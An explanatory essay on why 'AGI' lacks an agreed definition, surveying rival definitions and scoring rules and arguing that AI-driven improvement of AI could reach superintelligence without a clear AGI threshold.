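# Why AGI is ill-defined, and whether AI could improve itself to superintelligence without crossing a clear threshold

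## The terms and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive work. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term in 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, and people still disagree about which humans, which work and how close a match. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People often assume that AI will reach AGI first, that they will be able to see when it has, and that superintelligence will come later, if at all. Alternatively, AI systems could become good at one kind of work, improving AI, and reach superintelligence that way without AGI arriving on any particular day.

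### How developers build and improve an AI model

Developers create present-day AI models by training neural networks. A neural network consists of many layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network processes examples while a program measures how far off its output is and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Repeated often enough on enough data, this produces a network that can write an essay or find a fault in software, although no programmer wrote instructions for either task.

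The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly with further examples chosen for a particular purpose and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward signal if it succeeds. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check the answer or run the code. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. These let it work as an agent,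 a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

All of this uses computing power, or compute, and so does running the finished model. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain often gives a better answer to a hard question. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025, gains in ability came increasingly from post-training and from compute used to run the model, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from making models larger.

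A new model is usually better than the last one because somebody found a better recipe, such as cleaner data or a network design that learns more from the same number of chips. People find such recipes mainly by experiment. They change one thing, train a model (often a small one, to save compute), and compare the result with what they had before. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machinery and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Together they make up AI research in the broad sense, which many sources call AI R&D. According to Anthropic, big new ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, come years apart. In between,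 people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

Researchers usually measure whether a change has helped by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, the model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores get that high, and it is then of little use for telling strong models apart.

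A high score can also mislead, because test questions sometimes appear in the training data and many benchmarks cover only a narrow set of tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in real use.

Another difficulty is that an AI system's score on one kind of task is a poor guide to its score on the next. AI systems typically have a jagged profile, meaning that they are superhuman on some tasks and below human level on others. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Yet the following February, a report by Bengio and colleagues still listed counting the objects in an image among the things that leading systems struggled with. Particular examples go out of date fast, but this unevenness matters because it hardly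 ever occurs in people. Anyone who can win a medal at the Olympiad can count the apples in a photograph, so an examiner can skip the counting test for a human medallist but not for an AI system.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that AI might take over its own improvement is much older than any of these methods. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, stated it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in words people still quote. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

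Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left implicit that the process repeats. The first AI creates a second, the second a third, and each is better than the one before at intellectual work in general, including designing its successor.

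Good's argument assumes more than it uses. His premise is a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity, including law, poetry and diplomacy, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine that designed machines better than any living engineer but couldn't write a decent poem would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition. The same reasoning would still apply, since it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The other abilities would matter only if a machine needed them to be a good designer, and Good's paragraph gives no reason to think that it would or wouldn't.

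He had set a lower bar a few years before his famous 1965 wording. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote of a machine that is "good enough" and that people could put to work "designing an even better machine". That version also includes the intelligence explosion, but it does not mention surpassing the cleverest human at everything.

Many readers took from it a sequence in which AGI comes first, then self-improvement, then superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made this order explicit. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there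 will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. The same order is built into much everyday vocabulary. The glossary entry *AI Takeoff* defines a takeoff as the passage of an AGI from some threshold, "often discussed as 'human-level'", to superintelligence. If events follow this order, people will set the pace of AI research until AGI arrives, so a forecaster or a government can watch for AGI as a warning that this will change.

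Chalmers wrote, though, that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level". A system well below humans overall would be enough if it could improve itself or design better successors. He was cautious about this because the human race is the clearest example of something that can amplify intelligence in this way, and it is not obvious that anything less intelligent could.

Chalmers then restated the argument without the word intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. He used two abilities, G and H. A system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is some other ability that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and nothing intervenes, G grows from one generation to the next and H rises too. His example of G was programming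 ability, and his example of H was some specific kind of reasoning. He added that whether a given H rises with G is a question of fact, and he found it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then help more, is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for anything from a process in which humans still do almost all the work to one in which AI does all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon dwindle. Anthropic uses it only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". It is clearer to call Anthropic's version full recursive self-improvement and keep the plain term for the whole range. Otherwise two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory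 and still disagree about whether the process has begun there.

The word "self" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay that traces current company claims back to Good, asks what the self is supposed to be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the loop as an arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so the self need not be one program that rewrites its own code. In that analysis, the defining feature is that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. A company that hands more and more of its programming to AI meets this condition if the resulting models are better at producing the models after them, but the handover alone is not enough.

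### The rival argument

If the self-improvement loop can include people and AI systems with uneven abilities, it might start well before any system qualifies as AGI. The argument that superintelligence could arrive without a clear threshold builds on this possibility and consists of five claims.

1. AGI has no agreed boundary. People can agree on everything a system can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.
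2. AI research needs only some human abilities. A system could be very good at it and remain clearly worse than capable humans at much else.
3. Partial automation already speeds up AI research, and the gain can compound, because a better AI contributes more to the making of the next one.
4. Faster research can supply the missing abilities. What the system could not do at the start, its successors can.
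5. Since all this happens by degrees, people may recognise the crossing into AGI late, or not at all.

Each of the five claims can fail separately, with different consequences. The first concerns the meaning of "AGI". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes three people who believe they mean the same thing by the term. One means o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with tools attached; another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans; the third means one that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. If the three agreed on a test tomorrow, claim 1 would be false, but the pace of AI research would not change.

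A false second claim would weaken the argument more. Improving AI may require nearly everything that people can do, including judging what is worth trying and working well with others. If so, a system would have to be general already to be good at it, and the old sequence, with AGI first, would be right.

Claim 3 combines a report about the present with a prediction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that some version of the loop already operates, and cites the speedups that AI companies report from their own use of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is a little more cautious, saying that weak forms of the loop are "arguably already at play". The prediction rests on two mechanisms. A better AI can take over a larger share of the tasks in AI research, and a more efficient one can do more work on its existing tasks with the same chips. Either adds to the labour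 available for the next improvement. But a loop that already operates can still fade, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

Some arithmetic from Chalmers shows how that could happen. If a 10% improvement in one generation leads to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every generation is better than the last and the process never stops, but the compounded gain is only about 21%, far short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the underlying question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind can improve itself by using the improvements it has already made. Depending on the answer, he says, the result could be an intelligence "fizzle", a "combustion" in which growth speeds up gradually along with the wider economy,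 or an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the explosion requires implausible growth assumptions, a criticism he directs at Chalmers among others. AI researchers remain divided on whether such an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Even a loop that compounds might keep improving only the same few abilities. Claim 4 could then fail while claim 3 holds. In Chalmers's terms, G would grow but the H in question would not grow with it. A system might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but stay poor at tasks where success is slow to show or hard to define. Its abilities would be more uneven than before, and it would be doubtful whether to call it superintelligent.

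Claim 5 could be wrong even if the other four are right. It assumes gradual change, but there might be a sharp threshold, where a small gain in ability causes a sudden and visible change in the pace or kind of progress. The change might also be gradual and people might still follow it well, if they measure how much of AI research machines are doing instead of waiting for someone to announce AGI.

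## Why definitions of AGI disagree

### From a research banner to a company goal

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in an article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), Shane Legg came up with the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The website jasmi.news dates Legg's use to 2002, but the paper's date is probably more reliable because Legg is a co-author. Goertzel's 2007 book described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Gubrud compared machines with the brain and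 focused on the work they could take over, whereas the description in Goertzel's book focuses on the ability to learn and makes no comparison with humans.

The researchers who adopted the term wanted to change their field's direction. The 1990s were a low point for AI, and Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. The successes of the time were systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, remembers it as "a pejorative", because it implied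 that everyone else's work was trivial.

The meaning of AGI then shifted as software improved while robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry. According to Mitchell, the common definitions stopped covering physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Companies adopted the term and wrote their own definitions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman describes a common view of it as the point where AI matches humans at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), who collected these definitions in *Pathways to AGI*, regard them as political instruments because each draws attention to the abilities its company wants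 people to measure. By September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI had arrived or was imminent, many people were using the term for what Goertzel's generation would have called superintelligence.

### Which people and which tasks

"Human level" is a vague standard unless a definition specifies which humans. Fletcher and Khan point out that the company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or the average of all people. Some discussions compare one AI system with all of humanity. Researchers tend to be more specific, but they also disagree. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard for their AGI score, which covers ten domains. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires full AGI to reach expert level at roughly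 all human intellectual tasks.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so fluent writers of English set the standard for writing English. The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's ranking. If only five of 1,000 adults can draft a contract, and an AI system drafts contracts better than two of those five, it outperforms 997 of the 1,000. That puts the system above the 99th percentile of all the adults but below the median of those who can draft a contract.

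Definitions also disagree about which tasks count. The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter suggests a yardstick, but Morris and colleagues note that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also think a definition should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because law or custom could keep a capable system out of a job. Taken literally, the charter covers plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen among his five tests for AGI.

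Burnell and colleagues start from psychology instead of jobs. They list ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and propose reporting a system's standing on each separately. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real task that most people can do.

Even a complete list of tasks would not settle how many a system must perform well. Morris and colleagues decline to give a percentage. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are not good at everything either.

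### Level, tools and cost

Generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were already AGI because they were general, even though they were unreliable. Those models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine gains a much broader ability in mastering it.

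Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if the answers are often wrong. Their "Levels of AGI" combine breadth with performance. They use the levels to classify other definitions, including Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can), Murray Shanahan's (one that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human) and Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

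| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Narrow system at this level | Definition of AGI that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Legg; Shanahan; Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | |
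| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | (Superintelligence) |

On this scale, two people who both say "AGI" can be three levels apart. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 and listed no general system at any higher level. One weakness of the scale is that it treats every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). One of those levels requires competence across most human cognitive domains.

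Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its tools, because outsiders often cannot separate them. They admit that this has an odd consequence, much like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also stop a test from measuring what it was meant to. For example, a history quiz no longer measures memory if the system can search the web. The researchers conclude that the people compared with the system should at least have the same tools.

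Only some definitions of AGI include cost. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for this was 2047. The experts gave full automation of labour even odds only by 2116, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. They answered before the advances of 2026, so their forecasts are out of date, but the 69-year gap between such similar milestones suggests how much a forecast can depend on the wording.

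*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also takes resources into account, and its definitions put self-improvement before AGI, the reverse of the order that Chalmers made explicit. A system qualifies as "self-improving AI" at level 2 if, among other conditions, it keeps gaining capability relative to the resources it uses in at least one domain for seven consecutive days. Level 3, "Baby AGI", requires gains above a set rate in several domains, and level 4 is full AGI.

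### Skill or the ability to learn

All these choices concern what a system can do, which some researchers think is the wrong thing to measure. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may be weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how far the test differed from that experience. If one program learns an unfamiliar game in 20 rounds and another reaches the same standard after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, one speaker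 accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

The disagreement matters for self-improvement. A system that became an excellent AI researcher by absorbing every machine-learning paper ever written would get little credit under Chollet's measure, but it could still help build its successor. It would need the kind of ability Chollet has in mind only to the extent that its research involved unfamiliar problems, as good research often does.

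Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went furthest in removing humans from the definition. Informally, they took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- Υ(π), the result, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed so far.
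- μ is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The sum therefore runs over every computable environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of less than a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favor agents that try simple explanations first. Deep Blue earns almost all the reward available in chess, but it scores badly overall because chess is complex enough to have little weight and Deep Blue is useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude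 program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The formula determines which tasks count, and by how much, without referring to people. But nobody can calculate it, because no algorithm computes K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The formula also has no term for the computing resources the agent uses.

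### The claim that full generality is impossible

Some critics think the idea of generality is itself the problem. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that mental abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so much, but this also makes them poor long-term planners.

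A mathematical version of this objection uses the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a program has seen a string of ones and zeros and must predict the next digit. Exactly half of all strings that begin this way continue with a one, so every method is right half the time on average. A method can do better than chance only if some continuations are more likely than others, so no method can do better than chance in every kind of world.

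Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, combine both lines of criticism in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. In their view, existing definitions of AGI are either impossible to satisfy, inconsistent (because "general" in them actually means "human"), or impossible to assess.

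Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument in December 2025. They said the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people with finite lives can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

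Both sides could agree that people can learn a great many things that matter to them but could never learn everything. They would then disagree only about whether to call that ability "general", and a machine that could do everything people do would change the world just as much under another name. The no-free-lunch theorems are also not enough to prove the critics' case, because they give every possible problem equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight. A finite machine cannot excel in all environments, but a scale can rank systems even if none reaches the top.

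Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside human ability. They would measure this by how fast the system learns, which is better than using a fixed checklist that developers can train for. But much of the problem with defining AGI remains. Speed of learning differs from task to task, so somebody still has to choose and weight the tasks, and the paper leaves open which tasks count as useful.

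Their case for specialisation may matter more for recursive self-improvement than their definition does. They think an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task. By the same reasoning, the best AI for AI research might be able to do little else.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds the missing details into its definition. Majumdar writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) to mean that agent A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives the share of each task, a performance score Π, and a budget B of time, computing power and other resources. The agent must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth (succeeding on a large enough share of the tasks), transfer (experience with some tasks helps with new ones) and robustness to small changes. Majumdar argues that without T,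 μ, Π and B, "A is an AGI" is neither true nor false, just as "the shop is to the left" is incomplete until someone says which way you are facing.

One theorem shows that the same agent can pass a test of generality under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, then all of it on a task the agent does badly. The theorem is correct but is a weak objection to defining AGI, since nobody would accept a test of generality with only one task.

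Another theorem shows that an agent can stop qualifying as AGI when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks. An agent that fails none of the original tasks would no longer qualify if 6% of the mix became a task it cannot do. The proof covers only shifts larger than the allowed failure rate, although Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" shifts can have this effect. The agent in this example would still qualify after any shift of less than 5%, but an agent that had only just passed could fail after a tiny shift.

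Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no algorithm can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. If a perfect AGI checker existed, we could give it a program that first runs some computation and, if that ever finishes, behaves like an AGI. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work that out in every case.

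Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have a budget. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner can run the agent on every task and count its successes. The theorem also doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular agent. It shows only that no general method can judge every agent correctly over an unlimited range of tasks.

Self-improvement doesn't require an AI system to certify its own generality or its successor's. Majumdar infers that self-improvement schemes with this requirement are "ill-posed", which may be right. But AI researchers get by with comparing each new model with the last one, and an AI system doing their work could too. If the old model passes 600 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks and the new one passes 660 of another 1,000, a gap that large would occur by luck only about once in 200 tries if the models were equally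 good. A system can improve even if these comparisons are wrong fairly often. If eight out of ten accepted changes each improve it by 5% and the other two each make it 5% worse, it ends up a third better.

Majumdar concedes that an agent may improve measurably on the tasks it can observe, but warns that these gains may not carry over to a different distribution of tasks that it does not observe. This is a reason to doubt claim 4 of the rival argument, that faster research can supply the missing abilities, but it does not stop the self-improvement loop from starting.

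### Vague, ambiguous and contested terms

A word can be unclear in several ways, and the remedies differ. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates people who are clearly tall from people who clearly aren't. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has separate meanings that happen to share a spelling. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described another kind of word, the essentially contested concept, such as "art" or "democracy". Calling something a democracy is partly praise, so people who understand each other still argue about what deserves the name.

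The term "AGI" has all of these problems. OpenAI's definition is vague because "most" work has no exact boundary. A committee could fix that by choosing a percentage, much as the law sets adulthood at 18. The term is also ambiguous because OpenAI and Chollet define it differently. Aguilera Briones says that rival approaches like these measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. Speakers can resolve this ambiguity by saying which definition they mean.

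Neither remedy works if people care whose definition of AGI prevails. Aguilera Briones argues that calling a system intelligent judges its worth as well as describing it, so more evidence about what systems can do will not end the dispute. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. One condition is that the rival sides recognise a shared model example. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the obvious candidate, human beings, because they deny that humans have general intelligence.

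The term can still be useful without an exact definition. For example, people could plan around a forecast that AGI would arrive within twenty years. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation with driving to the Bay Area. For someone setting out from New York, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination, because the route is the same for days whichever part of it they want to reach. Near the end they have to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and passengers who had agreed until then may start to argue. On this view, the disputes have grown because AI has come close enough for the differences between definitions to matter.

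Definitions of AGI may be far apart, since a system with uneven abilities can meet one years before it meets another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that AGI had arrived by 2023. When Goertzel tried OpenAI's newest model in September 2026, he found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

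## How one system can pass and fail as AGI

People who agree on which abilities to test, and run the same tests on the same system, can still disagree about whether it is AGI if they use different rules to combine the results.

### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a way to measure AGI. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results, based on which scores tend to rise and fall together. Almost all major one-on-one intelligence tests now draw on this theory. The list has ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

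| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
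| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the address a user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy text and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
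| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are historical and don't show whether later models have filled the gaps. The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could reliably learn something new and keep it. Users worked around this by putting everything relevant, such as all of a project's code, into the text the model was working on. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength (here, handling long texts) covers for a weakness. They think this one uses a lot of computing power, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

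The paper describes the tasks and gives examples but provides no automatic exam. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade the results, so two careful graders may reach different totals. Full marks also require more than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

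### Other rules for the same results

The total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Other rules don't allow this, or allow less of it. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero. A weakest-link rule simply reports the lowest score. Here is what each rule gives for GPT-5, using the same ten numbers:

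| Rule | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of all ten domains | 57% |
| Geometric mean of all ten | 0% |
| Lowest of the ten | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean of the first five only (an illustration) | 80% |

Hendrycks and colleagues did not propose the last rule, which is only an illustration. Someone who wanted an AI for office work with text might care mostly about those five domains: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and working memory. If the pass mark were 50%, GPT-5 would pass by the first and last rules and fail by the other two. At 75%, it would pass only by the last, and at 100% it would fail by all four.

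The weight given to each domain also matters, though less. GPT-5's average rises to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double, and falls to 49% if the two long-term memory domains and speed count double instead.

The rules also differ on what counts as progress. If GPT-5 had scored 1 instead of 0 for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. A developer could raise the arithmetic mean by improving vision alone, but that would not raise the geometric mean while the memory storage score was zero.

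### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses, because human abilities depend on each other (reasoning needs working memory, for instance) and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest component, which fits poorly with adding up the parts.

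Fourati uses a family of averages called generalised means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, each between 0 and 1, and n is the number of domains. The exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low scores. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

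A system that scores 50% in each of two domains has the same arithmetic mean, 50%, as one that scores 90% in one and 10% in the other. The balanced system's score stays at 50% for every value of p, but the uneven system's drops to 30% at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 18% at p = −1 (the harmonic mean).

Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1 to get a coherence-based score. This score equals the arithmetic mean when a system does equally well in every domain, and falls further below it the more uneven the system's results are. GPT-5 gets about 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published one, and replaces zeros with one millionth so that the formula works for negative p.) Fourati also considers raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%. On the published domain scores, that change adds three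 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the coherence-based score from about 24% to about 54%.

The coherence-based score still depends on a choice, the range of p, though it looks less arbitrary than a single average. GPT-5's result is close to zero for nearly all negative values of p, so almost half of the range adds next to nothing to its score. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 also scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version of the model, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and easier puzzles would have supported a higher figure.

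### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

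Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre, who had called its home town "the birthplace of AGI". Their financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang didn't say what he meant by AGI.

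Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but had also suggested that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the publication he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

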